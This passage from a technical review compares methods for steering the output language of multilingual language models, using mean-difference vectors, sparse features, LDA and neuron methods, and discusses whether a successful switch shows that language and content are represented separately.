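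The unequal treatment of the methods matters more. The vectors' layer and strength were chosen from many options, whereas each prompt had one wording and no tuning. In multilingual BERT, one wording of a template gave the best result and another failed completely. The mean difference also subtracts the mean of the question's own language, so it uses information about the source language. The probe and LDA vectors lack this information because they only contrast the target with all other languages.

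The comparison may underrate the sparse-feature method. The sweep found its best result at layer 25 with strength 15, but the list of final settings gives strength 5. If the list is right, the published 42.3 is below what the method can do. The researchers could also test it at only five layers, the only ones with public autoencoders for this model. The amount of text also differed between methods, from 10 million tokens per language for the mean difference and the neurons down to 100,000 for LDA.

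### LangFIR and sparse dimensions

*LangFIR* tries to improve on the mean difference by keeping only a few sparse features. Many features that are always active on Portuguese text, for example, respond to punctuation or spaces and not to Portuguese. To remove these, the researchers list the features that are active in nearly all of a set of Portuguese sentences, then drop those that are also active in nearly all of a set of random token sequences of about the same length. In Llama 3.1 8B, this removes nearly every listed feature and typically leaves fewer than five per language. The steering vector is the sum of the remaining features' directions, each weighted by the feature's average activation.

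Without the filtering step, the share of outputs in the right language falls to about one eighteenth. The method works with ten sentences in the target language and needs no text in any other. But it needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, and training one takes far more computation than calculating a few averages.

The researchers compared the mean-difference method with seven other steering methods on three models that weren't trained to follow instructions. In the main task, the models had to translate an English sentence into a language that the prompt didn't name. The score was the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by the BLEU of those outputs, a measure of their overlap with a human translation. In a second task, the models read an English passage and had to answer a question about it in another language. This task was scored by F1, a measure of word overlap with the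 correct answer.

| Method | Translation, Gemma 3 1B | Translation, Gemma 3 4B | Translation, Llama 3.1 8B | Translation, average | Questions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the language | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| LangFIR's features | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| Mean difference | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| Mean difference on sparse features | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 | 14.2 | 15.6 |
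| Gated mean difference | 9.0 | 10.8 | 22.6 | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| LDA | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.7 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Overwritten entries, parallel text | 9.5 | 13.9 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Overwritten entries, one language | 3.3 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| PCA | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 13.2 |

The lead over the mean difference is 1.3 points on translation and 0.5 on questions, and on questions the mean difference did better in Gemma 3 4B (21.7 against 20.0). The researchers tuned every method on 20 sentences each in Chinese, Spanish, French and German. For the mean difference in Llama, they selected strength 10 on all three datasets. This was the highest value they tried, so a higher one might have closed the gap. For Gemma, neighbouring strengths differed by a factor of ten, so any method could have ended up far from its best setting.

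The averages also don't show how much the results differed between languages. In Llama, the mean difference scored 23.7 for Dutch and 19.7 for Vietnamese, while LangFIR's features scored 2.7 and 4.5. In the other ten languages, LangFIR's features averaged 27.3 and the mean difference 22.3. A method that relies on one to five features can probably perform very poorly when one of them doesn't control the output language. Also, neither Dutch nor Vietnamese was among the four languages used for tuning.

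Boyi Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced the gated mean difference. As *LangFIR* describes it, the method adds the vector only at steps where the two main features of the source language are active. In a switch from English to German, for example, the English features should be inactive once the model is writing German, so the method stops adding the vector and should do less damage to the rest of the text. On translation, it scored 0.4 points higher than the plain mean difference in Llama, but less than 60% of the plain mean difference's score in the two Gemma models. This is not a full test of the method, because the original steers three layers and the comparison steered only one.

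*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* reports better results for overwriting than the table suggests, but it compares overwriting with neurons, not with mean differences. On the same translation task in Llama 2 7B, the version that uses only target-language text scored 16.63, compared with 15.14 for the neurons of Tang and colleagues and 7.76 for those of Kojima and colleagues. Overwriting more entries gave more outputs in the right language but worse translations. The combined score still rose, from 13.62 with 50 entries to 14.91 with 100 and 15.80 with 400. Overwriting sets an entry to the same constant for every token, so any content stored there is lost. A mean difference shifts the entry and preserves the differences between tokens, which may be why it did about twice as well in the LangFIR comparison.

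### Single features, and steering combined with a prompt

*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* showed in 2025 that changing a single sparse feature can switch the output language, with success rates of up to about 90%. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, tested how much this damages the output. They look for features that are more active in one language than in five others on average, and use that difference as the steering strength. The results below are for unnamed-language translation, averaged over five target languages in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

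| Method | Outputs in the target language | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the language | 96.7% | 32.1 |
| Single sparse feature | 92.6% | 11.8 |
| Neurons (Kojima and colleagues) | 25.1% | 5.9 |

The comparison favours the sparse features because Zwirner and colleagues took the three highest-scoring features in every layer, 96 candidates per language in Llama, and reported the one that did best on the same 100 sentences. They did not test a mean difference.

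For each of German, Spanish and Chinese, they then gave Llama 100 English passages with questions and asked for answers in that language. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was correct.

| Target | Method | Answers in the target language | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Feature | 38% | 71% |
| | Prompt | 36% | 75% |
| | Both | 84% | 71% |
| Spanish | Feature | 80% | 55% |
| | Prompt | 29% | 62% |
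| | Both | 95% | 67% |
| Chinese | Feature | 82% | 58% |
| | Prompt | 20% | 65% |
| | Both | 96% | 57% |

Combining the feature with the prompt worked best in all three languages. If the two acted independently in German, at least one would succeed in 1 − 0.62 × 0.64 = 60% of cases. The observed 84% suggests that each makes the other more effective. The model may be about equally likely to start its answer in either language, so that two weak influences together can switch the language when one alone can't. ReCoVeR used mean differences instead of sparse features, and its results with instructions in the prompt are consistent with this.

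The last column shows no clear loss of correctness from steering, but it is based on few answers. The 65% for Chinese prompts is 13 correct answers out of 20. The researchers again reported the best of three features for each language, so the combined figures are probably somewhat too high, though hardly by enough to explain gaps of 48 points or more over prompting alone.

### Why the rankings disagree

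How prompts rank depends mainly on the task and the model. On translation, prompts beat every steering method in both *LangFIR* and the study by Zwirner and colleagues. On questions about an English passage, prompts did worse than the best steering method in both studies. *LangFIR* reports that the prompted models nearly always answered in English, and attributes this to the long English context. A short translation request has no such context, and web text contains many examples of such requests. However, even models without steering got an F1 score of 13.2 on the questions, more than prompts and several steering methods, probably because names and numbers are often the same in both languages.

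How LDA compares with the mean difference also varies between studies. LDA scored 23.6 against the mean difference's 84.5 in *CLaS-Bench*, but 22.7 against 22.2 on translation in *LangFIR*, which tested the base version of the same Llama model. The difference in data may explain part of this. *LangFIR* computes its vectors from 100 sentence pairs, far too few to estimate Σ for 4,096 entries if each sentence counts once. A common remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of Σ, and with a large constant the formula gives nearly the mean difference. If *LangFIR* did this, the two studies effectively tested different methods under the name LDA.

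Neuron methods also vary widely in quality. Tang and colleagues' method came close to the mean difference in *CLaS-Bench*, while Kojima and colleagues' method put only 1% of Llama's outputs into Chinese in a test by Zwirner and colleagues. We can therefore learn little from a claim to have beaten neurons without knowing which neuron method was tested.

The autoencoders also affect the results. In the two Gemma models, a mean difference on sparse features did almost as well as an ordinary one (14.7 against 15.3, and 23.2 against 23.9), but in Llama it scored 4.7 against 22.2. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that such failures may come from errors in how the autoencoder reconstructs hidden states, or from training data that doesn't cover all the languages. Yet LangFIR's features came from the same Llama autoencoders and scored 23.4, so these autoencoders do contain usable language features. *Multilingual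 Steering by Design* also found that autoencoders trained only on English steered nearly as well as multilingual ones, so missing languages are probably not the main cause.

The relevance judge in *CLaS-Bench* accepts any sensible answer, whereas BLEU requires particular words and penalises extra text. Zwirner and colleagues found that steered and prompted translations were both largely correct, but that the steered models kept writing afterwards. One German translation continues with a new English sentence, and a Spanish one ends in a long string of "2.2.2.2". This extra text lowers the score because they computed BLEU on the first 128 tokens. Cutting each output at the first line break would show how much of the gap between 11.8 and 32.1 comes from the translations themselves.

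## Does a successful switch show that language and content are separable?

Papers use words such as "separable" and "disentangled" for several different claims, and a successful switch supports some of them much better than others. Researchers derived the method by treating a hidden state as the sum of a language part and a content part. When the method turns a Russian answer into an English one with the same advice, it seems to have replaced the language part and left the content part alone, but it could have worked for other reasons.

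### Four claims of rising strength

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Readability | A linear classifier can tell the language from a hidden state. |
| Constant shift | Adding one fixed vector per pair of languages changes the output language, on average over all content. |
| Independence | Language and content occupy separate parts of the space of hidden states, so either can change while the other stays the same. |
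| Separate mechanisms | Different components of the model process language and content. |

Readability is the easiest to establish. Goncharov and colleagues trained a classifier using only the position along their language axis, and it identified the language with 96% to 100% accuracy for every language pair in two small models. Steering along the same axis still failed for Hindi. *Multilingual Steering by Design* defines a language vector as a direction that both captures the presence of a language and allows researchers to steer it, which assumes that readability and steerability go together.

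A successful switch is direct evidence for a constant shift, at least for the prompts, layer and strength in the experiment. It doesn't establish independence, which is a claim about every hidden state. If independence holds, adding the French vector to the English state for "dog" gives the state that the model would have had for "chien". A successful switch only requires the answer to be in French and make sense.

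The claim that language and content have separate mechanisms is about which components compute them, so it isn't simply a stronger form of independence. Separate attention heads could write language and content into overlapping directions, and a single layer could write them into separate directions. Adding a vector to the whole hidden state doesn't show which components produced that state.

### The vector may act as a cue

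The main objection to inferring independence from a switch is that the vector may work like an instruction. The words "Answer in French" also change the output language, but this doesn't show that English and French hidden states differ by a constant. The instruction adds information that later layers use to write French. A vector added at an early layer may add the same information directly, leaving the later layers to translate.

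Suppose the later layers work like a dictionary with two keys, a concept and a language. With the keys DOG and English the model writes "dog", and with DOG and French it writes "chien". A vector that changes only the language key switches every word, however irregular the dictionary is. A successful switch would show that the model has a language setting that a fixed vector can change, and that content is independent of the choice of output language. But it would leave open whether the states for English and French text are the same apart from a constant.

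After the last layer, no dictionary is left to consult. Whether the steered model prefers "chien" to "chat" then depends on

$$(h+\alpha v)\cdot(e_{\text{chien}}-e_{\text{chat}}) = h\cdot(e_{\text{chien}}-e_{\text{chat}}) + \alpha\, v\cdot(e_{\text{chien}}-e_{\text{chat}})$$

The second term is the same whether the sentence is about a dog or a cat, so the first term must determine which word the model chooses. In the earlier toy model, the first term is 6 and the second is 0. A vector can therefore work reliably at this point only if the English hidden state already ranks French words by meaning, which is close to what independence predicts. Success at layer 5 of 32 is compatible with both explanations, because the remaining 27 layers could do the translating.

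Steering works best at layers with many layers after them, and it mostly fails at the last ones. A switch therefore tends to succeed where the vector could be acting as a cue that later layers respond to, which makes it weaker evidence that language and content are independent. The late failures don't refute independence either, since a strong vector also makes the target language's most common words more likely at every position.

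Zhong and colleagues came closest to a last-layer test in a decoder-only model when they added an English-to-Japanese shift in Swallow. They applied the output matrix immediately afterwards, so no later layer could have translated the words. However, they don't mention testing the shift on words other than the 30 pairs they computed it from. The shift was concentrated in a small number of its 5,120 entries, which they take to represent language, with meaning spread over the rest.

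### What the mean difference averages away

The argument for subtracting means assumed that the language part is the same for every token of a language. To drop this assumption, let $h_{c,L}$ be the hidden state for meaning *c* in language *L*, and add a term for what is specific to the combination:

$$h_{c,L} = g + \lambda_L + \kappa_c + \gamma_{c,L}$$

As before, *g* is the common part and $\lambda_L$ is the language part. The content part is $\kappa_c$, and $\gamma_{c,L}$ is the interaction between content and language. For example, the German word "Schloss" means both "castle" and "lock", so an interaction may make the German state for a castle slightly closer to the states for locks than the English state is. By convention, the interaction averages to zero over all meanings in each language and over all languages for each meaning, because any nonzero average can be moved into the language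 part or the content part.

For a sentence and its translation, the difference between the two states is

$$d_c = h_{c,T} - h_{c,S} = (\lambda_T - \lambda_S) + (\gamma_{c,T} - \gamma_{c,S})$$

Averaging over all meanings removes the second bracket and leaves $\lambda_T - \lambda_S$. The mean difference is therefore the same vector whether the interaction is zero or large, and using more text doesn't change this.

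The toy model shows how a switch can succeed in both cases. The table gives the English states for a dog and a cat, and two possible sets of French states.

| Meaning | English | French, no interaction | French, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2.2, 3, 0.1) | (0.2, 3, 2.1) | (0.2, 6, 2.1) |
| Cat | (2.2, −3, 0.1) | (0.2, −3, 2.1) | (0.2, −6, 2.1) |

The mean difference is (−2, 0, 2) in both cases. Adding it to the English dog state gives (0.2, 3, 2.1), and the model writes "chien", as before. With the interaction, however, the steered state is 3 away from the model's real French state for a dog, which is farther than the vector's own length of 2.83. The switch still works because the right word only has to score higher than the others.

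There is some evidence that language and content interact in encoders. In the retrieval test by Libovický and colleagues, a trained matrix removed most of the errors that remained after subtracting the means. If a matrix *M* and a constant *b* turn an English state *h* into a French one, the difference between the two states is $(M - I)h + b$, where *I* is the identity matrix, and this depends on the content.

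Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, argue that mean-difference vectors in general tend to mix several concepts of meaning and style. Instead of averaging the differences between paired activations, they train a sparse autoencoder on the individual differences and find directions with distinguishable effects on the output. The same method could show whether the differences between translated pairs vary systematically, for example with script or formality.

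### A test on translated pairs

If the language part were truly constant, every translated pair would differ by the same vector. A direct test is to compute the share of the squared differences that the mean difference *v* explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|d_i - v\|^2}{\sum_i \|d_i\|^2}$$

In the toy model without interaction, the share is 100%. With interaction, each difference has a squared length of 4 + 9 + 4 = 17, and *v* has a squared error of 9, so the share is 1 − 9/17, or 47%. The switch succeeds in both cases, so the share shows a difference that the forcing rate doesn't. I know of no steering study that reports the share for a decoder-only model.

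The result would mean little unless the vector were tested on pairs that weren't used to compute it. Even if two languages had identical averages, a vector computed from *N* pairs would account for about 1/*N* of the squared difference on those same pairs, or 10% for ten pairs. The new pairs should preferably cover new subjects, such as recipes if the vector came from news, so that a difference in subject matter isn't mistaken for a difference in language.

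A random vector of the same length as *v* is an easy control to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it is almost at right angles to every difference, so adding it only increases the error. If *v* explains 60%, the random vector will score around −60%.

A vector for the wrong language is a stricter control. If the English-to-Spanish vector explained 50% of the English-to-French differences and the English-to-French vector explained 55%, most of the shift would be away from English or towards Romance languages, and little of it would be specific to French.

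The unexplained part contains ordinary variation as well as interaction, since even two French translations of the same sentence have different hidden states. To estimate this variation, a researcher could measure the squared distance between two wordings of a sentence in each language and average the results. If the variation is independent, the unexplained part should equal this average when there is no interaction, and only the excess is evidence against a constant shift.

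The unit of comparison also matters. Translations rarely have the same number of tokens, so the simplest approach is to average the hidden states over each sentence. But this averages over the interactions of individual words too, so the share could be high for sentences even if it is low for words. Tests on single words would avoid this problem, but they would cover only simple content.

Squared distance is also an imperfect measure of what affects the model's output, since a few entries with very large values can dominate it. A complementary test would replace the hidden state at the last position of a French prompt with the state from the English version plus *v*, then compare the next-token probabilities with the original ones. A small change would mean that the interaction has little effect on the output, even if its squared distance is large.

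### Removing language from multilingual BERT

Some of the best evidence for independence comes from the last layer of multilingual BERT, where no later layer can act on a language cue. *It's not Greek to mBERT* tried removing language information from the hidden states. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify which of 15 languages a hidden state came from, removed the directions the classifier used, trained a new one on what was left, and repeated this 20 times. The removed directions make up a language subspace. It could have as many as 300 of the 768 dimensions if each classifier used one direction per language, so removing it is a much larger change than subtracting a single language vector.

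Judged by automatic clustering, the split was clean. On a measure of how well clusters of last-layer states match the languages, the original states scored 80.5%. The score rose to 90.35% when the researchers kept only the language subspace and fell to 11.4% when they removed it.

The next test compared the words the model predicted for 6,000 tokens in English sentences before and after removing the subspace from both the hidden states and the output matrix.

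| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English among the most probable words | 92.1% | 86.8% |
| English among the top 10 | 78.3% | 41.4% |
| English among the top 50 | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| Similarity of the top 10 to the original word | 0.471 | 0.438 |

For "mother", the top ten included "father", "native", "mary" and "the" before the removal. Afterward these were gone, and most of the list was words for "mother" in languages such as Dutch, Russian, Greek and Persian. Noise alone should not have produced these translations.

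The most likely word was usually still English, probably because the input word was not masked and the model could copy it. The similarity fell by only 7%, but the paper gives no figure for unrelated words, so it is hard to tell how much this drop matters. Removing a random subspace of the same size would have been a useful control. The results support independence on average in one layer of one encoder, but they don't exclude an interaction that a linear classifier can't detect.

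### An English-to-French direction in the output matrix

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines what it means for concepts to be independent at the last layer of a decoder-only model. It calls two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once.

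They prove that if a concept has a direction of the right kind, adding that direction to the final hidden state changes the probabilities for that concept but not for concepts separable from it. This follows from the last-layer formula, where adding *v* changes the score of "queen" relative to "king" by $v \cdot (e_{\text{queen}} - e_{\text{king}})$, which is zero if *v* is at right angles to the difference between the two words' vectors.

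"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests whether Llama 2 7B has a direction for each of 27 concepts, four of which are language pairs. Each direction is the average difference between the output vectors of paired words. To test a word pair, the paper computes the direction from all the other pairs and measures how well the omitted pair aligns with it, so that the pair's own difference can't inflate the result. For 26 concepts, including all four language pairs, the word pairs aligned much better than 100,000 random pairs did.

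The French-to-Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, while the male-to-female direction did not. When Park and colleagues converted the French-to-Spanish direction into a steering vector and added it, the odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king" stayed roughly the same.

Word pairs also avoid the bias that unmatched text can add to a vector. Even if French text were mostly about men, the difference between "king" and "roi" would not reflect this.

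Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on how one measures angles, and training doesn't determine which measure to use. For example, doubling the first entry of every output vector and halving the first entry of every hidden state leaves all scores unchanged, but it turns the output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not. Park and colleagues therefore choose a measure that corrects for correlations between the entries of the output vectors, and under it most separable concepts are almost at right angles. The squared distances in the test on translated pairs are ambiguous in the same way, at least at the last layer.

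One exception was the direction from lower to upper case, which was at right angles to the French-to-Spanish direction but not to the other language directions. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while German capitalises all nouns. A vector towards German would then also push the model towards capital letters. This is correct for German, but it is a small case in which language and capitalisation vary together.

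*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes what the right angles prove. It reports that right angles occur practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. This is plausible, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64. The criticism weakens the evidence from right angles but doesn't affect the alignment of the held-out word pairs, which is good evidence for a constant shift between words in the output matrix. The experiments don't cover the middle layers, where most steering happens.

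### Copying the language and the concept separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested the middle layers using activation patching, which copies hidden states from one prompt into another. They gave Llama 2 7B two word-translation prompts, each with five solved examples. One was for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other was for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's hidden state at one layer from the Italian prompt into the Chinese prompt and recorded the model's prediction. The table shows the typical result over 200 pairs of prompts.

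| Layer of the copied state | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In layers 12 to 16, copying one hidden state changed the language without changing the concept. This switch could do very little damage to the content, but the reason it worked favours the cue reading. At that depth, the last token already contains the output language, while the word to translate is still stored at an earlier position. Language and concept are separate because they are in different places, and later layers combine them. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the model may compute a function vector, which represents a task such as "write the answer in Italian" and makes later layers carry it out.

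This would also explain why a language vector can work well in the middle of a model. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, the layers that worked best in Llama-3.1-8B were 13 and 15, which are in the same range. The two models are different, so the match may be a coincidence. The order may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Constanza Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

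Dumas and colleagues then asked whether a model's representation of a concept depends on the language. Under one hypothesis, a concept has the same representation in all languages, and the language is represented separately. Under the other, the two are always entangled, and the model needs a different translation process for each pair of languages. They averaged the hidden states for a word over five prompts with different input and output languages, then inserted the average at the position of the word in a French-to-Chinese prompt. If concept and language were entangled, the average should be a useless mixture, but inserting it raised the probability of the correct Chinese word.

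The same improvement appeared in other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B. The averaged states also worked when the prompt asked for a definition instead of a translation. The resulting definitions matched dictionary definitions about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when given the word directly.

This is the best evidence for a shared concept representation in the middle layers, but it can't rule out an interaction. Averaging the earlier sum over *k* languages gives

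$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_L h_{c,L} = g + \bar{\lambda} + \kappa_c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_L \gamma_{c,L}$$

If the interactions in the five languages are unrelated, averaging reduces the squared size of the last term to a fifth of its value for one language. The average therefore removes most of the interaction, as the mean difference does. The experiment shows that the shared part $\kappa_c$ is large enough to use alone, but it does not show that the language-specific part is small.

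The improvement may even be a sign that language and content interact. Averaging over different prompts with the languages held fixed didn't help, so the gain seems to come from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. If the German word is ambiguous and the Dutch, Spanish, Russian and Chinese words aren't, the average will favour the right meaning. An ambiguity found only in German is an interaction between language and content. The researchers also point out that they tested only very simple concepts, not words such as "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

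### Separate features and separate heads

A 2025 study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the strongest support for separate mechanisms. The researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke the model's computation into sparse features and found groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. They then replaced one group at a time.

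- Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The new features came from an English prompt but worked in all three languages.
- Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- Replacing the features that detect the prompt's language changed the output language and kept the operation and the operand.

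The replacements needed the synonym features at six times their normal activation, although the features began to take effect at a similar level, about four times, across the languages. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three. The method also can't explain how features change the model's attention, which seems important in this task.

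The cue objection applies to the language swap, since the researchers changed features in the first few layers. Later in the model, they found features for saying a particular word in a particular language, such as "large" in French. These features depend on both content and language, like entries in the two-key dictionary. The model seems to keep the two apart for much of the computation and combine them before writing the word. This is consistent with a broader test on translated paragraphs, where the languages shared many more features in the middle layers than at the beginning or end.

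*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports switching the output language through a small set of frequently active language features in the final layers. This switch is harder to explain as a cue because little computation remains at that point. Models retrained with different proportions of English also shared representations across languages, even when no language dominated the training data. The sharing is therefore less likely to result only from training mostly on English.

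Attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, may also have separate roles. *Translation Heads* (2026) identifies some heads in Google's Gemma 3 models that handle translation and others that handle the target language. Averaging a language head's output gives a vector, and applying the output matrix to that vector shows which words it favours. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the English-to-French vector favoured "à", "la", "que", "tout" and "des". These are very common words, like those that filled multilingual BERT's output at high steering strength.

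In the 4-billion-parameter model, the English-to-Portuguese vector instead favoured "Brazilian", "Portuguese", "Brazil" and "São". The first three are English words for the language or a country where people speak it. This looks more like a label for later layers to act on than a direct push towards Portuguese words, so it fits the cue reading. The vector also links the language to a place, which may be related to the cultural side effects of language vectors. One vector in one model is weak evidence for either point.

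A simple experiment could test whether a language vector computed from text works as an instruction. A researcher would run the same English questions with "Answer in French" and with "Answer in English", then subtract the average hidden state for the English instruction from the average for the French one. If the resulting vector pointed the same way as the text-based vector and could replace it at a given layer, the text-based vector would probably be working as an instruction at that layer.

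### Content that depends on the language

Some evidence that language and content are entangled comes from the English-leaning middle layers. Zhong and colleagues asked models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers of Llama 2 favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start. The correct answer, April, appeared only in the later layers, as the prediction shifted to Japanese. In this example, the late conversion changed the answer as well as its language, which a pure change of language should not do. The bilingual model LLM-jp didn't make the mistake. The researchers used only a small set of such questions, and the output matrix gives an imperfect view of the middle layers.

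Training in a second language may also change the content a model represents in English. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models with the same design, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. They compared where 1,000 English concepts fall along 50 contrasts. In their illustration, a model that has also learned another language may place "wedding dress" at a different point between red and white.

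One study measured how much each bilingual model's concepts differed from those of an English-only model, then subtracted the typical difference between two English-only models trained with different random seeds. A positive result means that the second language changed the concepts by more than chance would. All 32 comparisons were positive, whether the models had the same amount of English or the same total training, and whether or not they were trained on the same English documents. In the strictest comparison, with equal amounts of English from different documents, the median excess was 0.18. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers, where other studies place the shared concepts.

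Mukherjee and colleagues stress that the differences remain after aligning the two models by rotating one onto the other. This adds little support, because a rotation preserves distances and angles. Their main measure seems to compare each concept with contrasts from the same model, so a rotation can't affect it. That would explain why two different rotations gave exactly the same average, 0.386. The finding doesn't depend on the alignment, though, since it concerns how the English concepts relate to one another within each model.

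The size of the effect depends on the measure. On the main measure, the hidden states of the bilingual models differed far more than their input vectors did (0.386 against 0.014). But when the researchers compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, the excess was only 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.016, and it was smaller than for the input vectors (0.029). Each bilingual condition had only one random seed. The models have 310 million parameters, far fewer than the models in most steering experiments, and the researchers did not measure whether the differences affect the models' output.

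This result is evidence against a content part that is neutral between languages, but language and content could still be independent within a single model. If English and Chinese share one representation of a wedding dress, that representation should reflect what the model learned from both languages, so English concepts should shift when Chinese is added to the training data. A model that kept its languages entirely apart would show less of this effect. With a shared representation, a vector could change the output from English to Chinese without changing the content part, which would still mix English and Chinese associations.
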